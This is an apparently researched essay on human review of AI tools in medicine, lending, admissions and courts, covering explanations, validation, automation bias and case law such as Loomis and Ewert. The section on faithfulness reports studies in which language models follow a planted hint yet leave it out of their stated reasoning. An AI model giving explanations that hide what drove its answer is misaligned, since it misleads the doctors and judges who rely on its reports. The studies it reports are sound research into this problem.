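*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied three departments of a major US hospital where radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first view without giving a reason, which left the radiologist less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the results into account. They went back to the scan and tried to work out what might have led to the tool's result. Radiologists in the other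 two departments generally didn't do this, and the results had little influence on their final judgements.

The lung cancer radiologists could question an opaque tool because an expert who looks in the right place can see a suspicious spot. A judge can reread a defendant's record, but she cannot tell from it that he is going to miss court. She would find it much harder than a radiologist would to work out what a complex model had based its score on.

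Another response is to stop combining the model's output with the professional's judgment. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles in an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but they also estimate that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists can learn to combine the information correctly. Better training might therefore justify keeping AI as a supplement to radiologists' judgment.

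### Explanations added afterwards

Developers often try to compensate for opacity with a post-hoc explanation, a second calculation that estimates which inputs most raised or lowered a particular score. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that such an explanation can't match the model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. It must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the reviewer doesn't know which ones.

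An imperfect explanation may still help a reviewer notice mistakes. *The Power of Disagreement* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with loan evaluators. Each evaluator first made an independent decision, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the main factors behind the recommendation.

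The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu says in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that showing evaluators the factors made their overrides more selective and more effective, but not much more frequent. The useful overrides came when the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent. An evaluator who doesn't understand the whole model can still be suspicious of, for example, a recommendation to reject an applicant when the factors shown are mostly in the applicant's favour.

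Showing evaluators the factors behind the algorithm's output helped only when they had plenty of information. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, reports that doing so reduced the benefit of collaboration when information was limited. Perhaps evaluators with few facts had little to test the algorithm's reasons against. If so, explanations may be least useful in settings like bail hearings, where the judge often knows little beyond the record.

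A related experiment at a microloan company in Asia points the same way. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators improved on the machine's decisions when they had both extensive information and explanations, but not when they had only one of these. Arizona State University's *Better together: How AI plus people improves some decision-making* (2025) gives the default rates:

| Who decided | Share of loans that defaulted |
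|---|---|
| Company staff, before AI | 12.8% |
| People with about 70 facts per applicant | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with the same facts | 5.2% |
| People with the same facts, AI and explanations | 3.1% |

These are large differences, but a lender can also lower its default rate by turning more people away. The 2026 experiment is more informative on this point because it also counted wrongful refusals. Lu reports that collaboration reduced them without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

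Loan experiments are more encouraging than most research on explanations, which includes studies where explanations made people accept more wrong suggestions. Explanations can also cause unhelpful disagreement. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that users already have beliefs about cause and effect, for instance that people on low incomes default more. An explanation makes any conflict with those beliefs more noticeable, and in the paper's field experiment this affected the quality of people's decisions. A reviewer might then override a score because its explanation contradicts her general beliefs, even though nothing about the case is unusual.

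Some reviewers may prefer not to see why a model made its prediction. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. If an agency offers explanations only as an optional extra click, few staff may open them.

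Post-hoc explanations are least satisfactory when recorded as the reasons for a decision. If a parole board copies "high risk because of early first arrest" into its decision and the explanation is wrong, the prisoner will spend his appeal disputing something that had little to do with his score. Models that write their own reasons raise a similar problem.

### When equally good models disagree

Complex models can also be arbitrary in ways that a reader cannot detect from a single score. Retraining a model on slightly different data may produce one that is just as accurate overall but rates many individuals differently. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used this property in an experiment at a highly selective US university, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

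Two models predicted whether a university would admit an applicant. Both used the same inputs and method, but one was trained on one year of past applicants and the other on two. Their AUCs on one set of past applications were almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.88. Yet the two models put 73% of the 19,545 new applicants in different deciles (tenths of the range, from 1 to 10). The average gap across all applicants was about one and a half deciles.

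For each applicant, admissions officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random. The experiment tests whether an applicant's chances depend on which model supplied the score. It doesn't test whether officers make good use of information about uncertainty, because they saw neither the other model's score nor an estimate of how uncertain the prediction was.

The choice of model seemed to have very little effect on decisions. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues also conclude that the effect was small, and say that their data rule out one of more than about one percentage point.

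That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. Among the 1,099 applicants whom the first model placed three deciles higher than the second did, 5.3% got in when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower. Lee and colleagues list this as a negative effect, apparently because of a sign error. The difference may still be due to chance, since applicants with a gap of five deciles got in more often when officers saw the lower score.

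The result has two possible explanations, and Lee and colleagues could not distinguish between them. Officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them as a rough guide and discounted small differences. The second would be a sensible way to use an opaque score. But if officers mostly ignored the scores, applicants were safe from arbitrary predictions only because the predictions had little effect, and the university had little reason to make them.

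The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the score came without a suggested decision. A reviewer with only a few minutes and little information in the file might be influenced much more by which model her agency had bought.

### How much accuracy complexity buys

Rudin thinks agencies should avoid these problems by using models people can read. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age and number of convictions, a simple model can usually match a complex one. Her best-known example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

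Research on criminal records gives her a good deal of support. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. They suggest that complex models help most with data that contain complicated patterns, such as images, sound and text. A criminal record is usually a short list of facts, so it may contain few such patterns. In Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges, a machine learning model outperformed only slightly more of the judges than the city's points table did. That improvement is probably too small to justify giving up a tool that a defence lawyer can check on paper.

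Rudin's argument is harder to apply to medical images, because nobody has a short list of facts that can replace a mammogram. A hospital that insisted on a fully readable model might miss more cancers, so her recommendation is strongest for the short records that courts use.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for advanced machine learning in real use in criminal risk assessment and found only one example, a random forest used by Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest opacity may be one reason such models have not spread. Richard Berk, the criminologist who developed the forest, evaluated it in *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions and recidivism* (2017). The forecasts didn't change the overall release rate, but they seemed to change which prisoners the board released, and rearrests appeared to fall. This is encouraging, but it is one study by the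 model's developer, and forecasts were not randomly assigned.

Most of the research in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review comes from the United States, but police in Durham, England, also used a risk model, a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool. It helped custody officers decide which suspects to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes the tool, which had 509 trees and 34 inputs, most of them about past offending. It sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending over two years, and only those at moderate risk were candidates for the programme.

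The designers in Durham deliberately made the tool more likely to overestimate someone's risk than to underestimate it. That was a policy choice much like the cut-offs in a release matrix, but an officer couldn't have detected it from a suspect's rating. The force has since stopped using the tool.

Because there are so few examples, nearly everything researchers know about judges and risk scores comes from points tables. Judges may not override a random forest as freely, or for the same reasons.

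### Trials instead of explanations

The philosopher Alex John London gives the best-known reply to Rudin's kind of argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors already rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They trusted both drugs because careful testing showed they worked. Plausible theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong, so London thinks it can be dangerous to choose a model with a convincing explanation over a more accurate one without it.

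He asks for careful validation, and a widely used sepsis tool shows what can happen without it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, provided hundreds of US hospitals with a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert level examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all patients.

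Epic later released a new version of the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. That should make it fit local conditions better, but a good result in one hospital is then weaker evidence that it will work in another, because each hospital runs a somewhat different model.

Breast screening comes much closer to London's standard. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, a neural network gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read those with the highest score, with suspicious areas marked by the network. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings.

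Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore followed the women for two years and reported in 2026 how many were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, which often means that screening missed it. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could easily be chance, but the result is good evidence that the much lower workload did no harm.

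A German study of 463,094 women (Eisemann et al., 2025) also found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so this comparison is less reliable. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

MASAI is so useful because it tested the combination of the network, the radiologists, and the rule for deciding who reads what. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the network was more accurate than most radiologists but didn't help them, so a hospital that had measured only the network's accuracy would have wrongly expected an improvement.

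Validation can replace the check by outsiders better than it can replace the other three functions. If independent researchers can test a model on many cases, they will learn more about its average accuracy than they would by reading its code. Validation also gives professionals part of a reason they can put on record. A doctor can write that a tested tool flagged the patient, much as she might cite a drug trial. That may be enough to justify calling a patient back for a second scan, but it is a much weaker reason for jailing a defendant, because he can't dispute an average.

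Validation can't replace the other two functions. A doctor who reads the MASAI results still doesn't know what the network used in her patient's mammogram or what it left out. Tests on particular groups can help a little. If they show that a model predicts badly for recent immigrants, a reviewer has reason to be wary when it scores one. But she still has to recognise when someone is unusual in a way that nobody has tested.

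Courts would also struggle to validate a model as thoroughly as breast screening programmes can. Most missed cancers eventually show up, whereas nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. This selective labels problem affects simple tools too, but a judge who can read a points table can also check whether it makes sense. With an opaque model, she would depend much more on tests that are hard to do properly.

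### What happens to the reviewer's skill

The safeguard in supplementary use is a reviewer who could have made the decision herself, and working with AI may gradually weaken that ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. All 19 doctors were very experienced.

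Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After they started using it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. That fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming if the AI caused it.

But the study was not randomised, and other things may have changed. Doctors who were using the AI after its introduction found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. A tool designed to find more growths is unlikely to make doctors find fewer, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months may also be too short to distinguish lost skill from a temporary lapse in attention. The study is a good reason to run a longer trial, but it is weak evidence that the doctors had become less skilled at finding polyps.

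Inspectable models might protect skill better than opaque ones. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper on AI in healthcare, argues that doctors who can follow a model's reasoning can compare it with their own and decide whether to change their minds. They may learn from the model this way even when they reject its advice. This seems right for doctors who have time to make the comparison, but no experiment has yet shown that it preserves skill over the years.

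Trials like MASAI can't settle the matter either, because most of their radiologists learned to read mammograms before AI was common. A hospital would have to repeat the test with people trained alongside the software. The closest evidence from risk assessment comes from Allegheny, where newer screeners seemed no worse than senior ones at compensating for wrong scores. But the screeners there could read most of the information used to calculate the score.

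## Language models that give both a rating and its reasons

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can read a whole case file and return a risk rating with a written justification. Unlike a structured tool, which uses only the facts on its list, it can also use letters, interview notes and lawyers' arguments, which previously only the reviewer took into account. Its output looks much like a report the reviewer could have written. NEJM Clinician reports that doctors increasingly use these models to help with diagnosis, and the best trials with professionals come from medicine.

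### One defendant, two outputs

Suppose the file on the man arrested for theft runs to 40 pages. Besides his record, it contains a letter from his new employer, a note from his lawyer explaining that he missed last year's hearing because his daughter was in hospital, and an arrest report in which an officer calls him "evasive". The PSA uses none of this extra material and gives him a 4 for failure to appear.

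A language model given the same 40 pages might return "high risk of failing to appear", followed by a paragraph of reasons: the defendant has missed a hearing before, has another charge pending, and has only just found work, so he has little to keep him in the area. The judge can check each of these facts. She may also notice that the paragraph counts his new job against him, whereas she would count it in his favour, and that it leaves out his daughter's illness. She would learn much less from an opaque model that gave only a score.

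But she can't tell whether the officer's remark raised the rating, because the remark was in the text the model processed but the paragraph doesn't mention it. In the earlier notation, a model given the whole file receives the recorded facts (*X*), much of the private information (*U*) and a good deal of noise (*e*).

| What the judge might ask | PSA report | Language model's rating and reasons |
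|---|---|---|
| Are the facts correct? | She can check all nine | She can check the ones the reasons mention |
| Did anything else affect the rating? | No, the formula is public | She can't tell |
| How much did each fact count? | The points show it | The reasons may suggest it, but may be wrong |
| Would the same file get the same rating next month? | Yes | Perhaps not, if the model's version or settings change |
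| How many people with this rating return to court? | Local records can show it | Local records can show it, but only for one version of the model |

The model's paragraph of reasons also makes a decision easier to defend. If the model had rated the man low risk and he had committed a crime after the judge released him, she could point to specific reasons about him. Those reasons would protect her just as well even if the model had not based its rating on them. But a judge who copies the paragraph into her ruling meets Kemshall's standard for a defensible decision only if she has weighed the reasons herself.

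### A language model in the judge's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from the Dane County trial to compare Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, with a judge on real bail cases. For each arrestee, they gave the model the facts used to calculate the PSA, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, in the sample as a whole and in every subgroup. The two generally did not differ significantly in how often they would have released someone who went on to miss court or offend.

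This is weak evidence about how well a language model can assess risk. Llama 3 received only 12 facts about each person, whereas the judge also had the hearing. The comparison therefore didn't test a language model's main advantage, which is that it can process the whole file. The prompt also included an instruction to weigh the risk of needless jail against the risk of misconduct, but didn't specify how much each should count. As with the PSA's recommendations, Llama 3's harsher decisions may reflect a lower threshold for cash bail rather than worse predictions. Llama 3 is also several generations old.

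Ben-Michael and colleagues' prompt asked Llama 3 for a 0 or a 1, followed by a detailed explanation. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before it. Llama 3 therefore gave its decision before it produced the explanation, so the explanation can't have contributed to the decision.

Asking a model for its reasons before its rating lets the reasons influence the rating, but doesn't guarantee that they will. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sarkar, argues that a model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to how it produced that answer. The explanation is therefore unlikely to come from introspection.

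### Do the stated reasons drive the answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly in a commercial model, so they change the question and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and its reasoning. Taking one step of the reasoning at a time, the researchers blanked out the part of the question that step relied on and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

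Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the answer often doesn't depend on the stated reasoning. That is only partly convincing, because a sound conclusion can rest on several facts. A judge with three good reasons to order supervision would probably still order it if she had only two.

Removing steps slightly reduced accuracy for all three models, by between one and five percentage points, even though the paper reports that it improved answers more often than it harmed them. The paper compares the share of wrong answers that removal corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled. The models had initially got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong, so a higher rate of correction could still leave fewer right answers overall.

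Their experiment with hints is much stronger evidence. Without a hint, the models answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added a line saying that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Following a hint can be reasonable, since the person asking might know the answer, but the hint almost never appeared in ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations, and it appeared in only about half of Claude's.

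A case file can easily contain a hint of this kind, such as an earlier officer's note reading "high risk, do not release". If the model's rating follows the note but the model gives only the man's record as its reasons, the judge will think that two assessors independently reached the same view. The radiologists made the same mistake when they treated an AI's prediction as separate from what they had already seen on the scan.

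Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models worked examples in which the right answer was always option B. When B was wrong in the next question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time.

Other research suggests that faithfulness depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep producing reasoning long after reaching an answer. Choosing between low, moderate and high risk may not require intermediate steps as a long calculation does, so the reasons a model states for a risk rating could be especially unreliable. None of these studies tested risk ratings, however.

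Researchers also disagree about the tests themselves. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests don't suit explanations that a model writes about itself, partly because they rarely separate the effect of removing a fact from the effect of changing the prompt at all. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. If they do, they are useful to an agency even when incomplete. Staff could change the missed hearing in a copy of the man's file, run the model again, and see whether the rating falls as the explanation implies.

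A model that gives the same answer repeatedly still needs this kind of check. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which evaluates several models on 150 medical exam questions, warns that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are all misleading signs of a faithful explanation. A supervisor who gets "high risk" from two models still does not know why they agree.

### Doctors with wrong advice

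Researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot.

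*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports this trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Doctors who received sound advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained the planted errors. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases. Only three of those cases contained errors, so if the errors lowered scores only in those three, the gap there was about twice as large.

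The trial shows that wrong advice does harm even when doctors are trained and free to ignore it. But both groups had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice. It also can't show how often chatbots make such mistakes in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a trial of a way to reduce over-reliance on AI advice. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

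This result is promising, but it doesn't show that the doctors became better at scrutinising advice. The traffic light combined the ratings of three other language models, so it gave the doctors new information about which recommendations were wrong. The traffic light would help much less if all the models made the same mistake, for example by treating an officer's unfounded remark as fact.

One trial with real patients showed less sign of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had or hadn't used a chatbot before the consultation. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, although the notes would be just as similar if doctors had ignored the chatbot.

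### Reasons, citations and misplaced confidence

A common worry is that fluent reasons make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but identified no study that had tested it directly. Two 2026 experiments now provide some evidence.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. One group had no AI, and the other three each received a different kind of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than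 those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how often radiologists repeated GPT-4's errors. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. They repeated the error most often when GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, adopting its wrong first choice in 80% of such cases. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasons help doctors to find and correct the model's errors.

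Part of the benefit came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when asked for a plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where every format was equally right or wrong. But it still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice, so the reasons may have helped doctors to accept good advice.

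Citations can lead doctors to abandon a correct answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could change their own.

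The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Every doctor followed the same sequence, so some of the corrections might have come from thinking again. The results are more worrying for the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong.

| Doctor's view of CORA's citations | Kept the right answer |
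|---|---|
| No passage supported CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one passage supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the citations at random. Doctors who were already unsure of their own answer may have been more inclined to think the citations supported CORA's. Still, it is striking that so many deferred to CORA after a step designed to make them check the evidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Similarly, the missed hearing cited by the bail model is in the man's file, but that doesn't show he is a high risk.

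### What is left for the reviewer to add

Several medical trials suggest that a reviewer may have little to add if a model receives everything she reads. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let some doctors use GPT-4 on written cases while others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

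Later results are only somewhat more favorable to doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors using AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that also found no advantage for doctors working with AI over AI alone.

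Most published trials used models several generations old, such as GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024). Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case that reviewers add little accuracy. The model's age matters less in the trials with planted errors, because the researchers supplied the mistakes. Doctors may even check newer models less if they rarely see them fail.

But written cases are a poor test of what a reviewer can add. The doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor has almost no information that the model lacks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed text rather than live consultations. A judge can ask the man about the missed hearing, and a probation officer can telephone his employer. They can also find out that something in the file is false,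 which a model can't do if it has only the file.

How much this matters depends on the setting. The new allegation gave Colorado's hotline teams an advantage over their score, but it was written down, so a language model could also consider it. That might greatly reduce the teams' advantage, though they could still ask a teacher for more details. In court, a judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies detention.

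Those who think checking is useful can point to CORA's citations. Doctors who judged at least one citation supportive gave a correct final answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 65.5% when they found no support. Checking can also catch an invented conviction or a misread date, which might otherwise do serious harm. It is worthwhile even if the stated reasons don't reflect how the model produced the rating, because a false statement about the defendant shouldn't be in the record.

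Checking the stated reasons is a more limited review than it appears, though, because it won't reveal what the model left out, such as the daughter's illness. To notice the omission, the judge has to read the file herself, preferably before she sees the rating, and then the model saves her little time. *AI Consilium* mentions an earlier trial in which doctors using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer.

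Some problems also cannot be seen in a single case. To find them, an agency could remove remarks such as "evasive" from a thousand old files, run the model again on each, and count how many ratings change. The results would stay valid only while the agency kept using the same version of the model. Chanda and colleagues chose an open model for CORA partly because a clinic can run it on its own computers and decide when to replace it.

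## What the law asks of the human reviewer

A tool's legal status depends mostly on whether a person really made the decision, regardless of how much explanation comes with the score. Courts and legislatures differ on what counts as a person making the decision, and on who bears the loss when the person's review was only a formality.

### Loomis: a score may support a sentence but not decide it

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included a score from COMPAS, the commercial tool with a secret formula, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision, and risk tools that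 suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. He mainly argued that the constitution entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check a score whose formula the company kept secret. The court answered that he could check the score's inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, and he was free to argue that other facts made the score misleading. Loomis could have corrected a wrong number of arrests, but he still had no way to show that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

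He also objected that COMPAS describes groups, while a sentence should fit the individual. The court agreed that a score can't identify a particular high-risk person, but expected judges to make up for this by using their discretion. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with about 10% of scores. This reasoning relies heavily on overrides, which Angelova and colleagues found made predictions worse for most of the bail judges they studied. The court also rejected a third argument, that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account, partly because it thought that including sex made the scores more accurate for both men and women.

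Under the ruling, a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Yet the court allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. These rules are hard to reconcile, because if ten people are heading for prison and a judge diverts the four with the lowest scores, the scores have determined which six go.

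In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court concluded that the sentencing judge had given the score "little or no weight". It relied on his statement, at a hearing after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS. The court was right to consider whether the score changed the sentence, but a judge can't reliably judge that in hindsight, especially when he is defending his decision. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the ruling but said that judges must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court could at least examine that reasoning, although a judge can write sound reasons for a decision that the score has already influenced.

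### Do the written warnings change anything?

The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and give the judge five cautions: the formula was secret, scores described groups, some studies had raised concerns about racial disparities, nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and its developer had designed it for corrections staff, not sentencing.

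The case gives some reason to doubt that such warnings work. Loomis's report had warned that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still presented the score as a factor in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited it when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because it took the warning as evidence that the judge had known the score's limits, even though he may not have followed the warning.

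ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes Slobogin, a law professor, who predicted that a high score would still make someone much less likely to get the minimum sentence. The cautions are also the same in every report, which limits what a judge can do with them. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 5. By contrast, the warnings that helped doctors resist a chatbot's errors were specific to each case.

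Some states have legislated against the opposite problem, that judges will ignore the score. The Loomis opinion lists Kentucky among the states whose statutes required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment. A judge could satisfy both kinds of rule by mentioning the score and then listing her other reasons, regardless of what persuaded her.

### Ewert: the agency must check that the tool works

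The lack of a local validation study led only to a warning in Wisconsin, but a similar gap decided a case in Canada. Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder when he challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess his risk. He argued that no research had shown they were valid for Indigenous offenders. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for him on this point by seven votes to two in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools* (2018).

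The prison service must by statute take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate, up to date and complete, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*. In the ruling, which Law Times summarises, the court counted the results of a risk tool as "information". A prisoner's file can therefore be inaccurate even if every conviction in it is recorded correctly, because the score calculated from those convictions may be wrong for people like him.

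The service had broken its duty by disregarding the possibility that the tools were biased and doing nothing to check. Ewert didn't have to prove that they were. But the court did not find that the service had violated his constitutional rights, meadowlakeNOW reports.

It makes sense to give this duty to the agency, because a parole officer can see from a file whether someone has a conviction, but finding out whether a tool overrates Indigenous prisoners' risk requires data on the outcomes of many of them. Wisconsin warns judges about this uncertainty and leaves them to deal with it in each case. The Canadian ruling applies a statute about federal prisons, so a hospital or a bail court wouldn't automatically have the same duty. A duty to take "reasonable steps" also leaves open how much validation is enough.

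### When following a score counts as letting it decide

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, this is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers, because an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee approve every output.

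The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used its scores when deciding whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it didn't matter that staff at the bank in question might be involved, because a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

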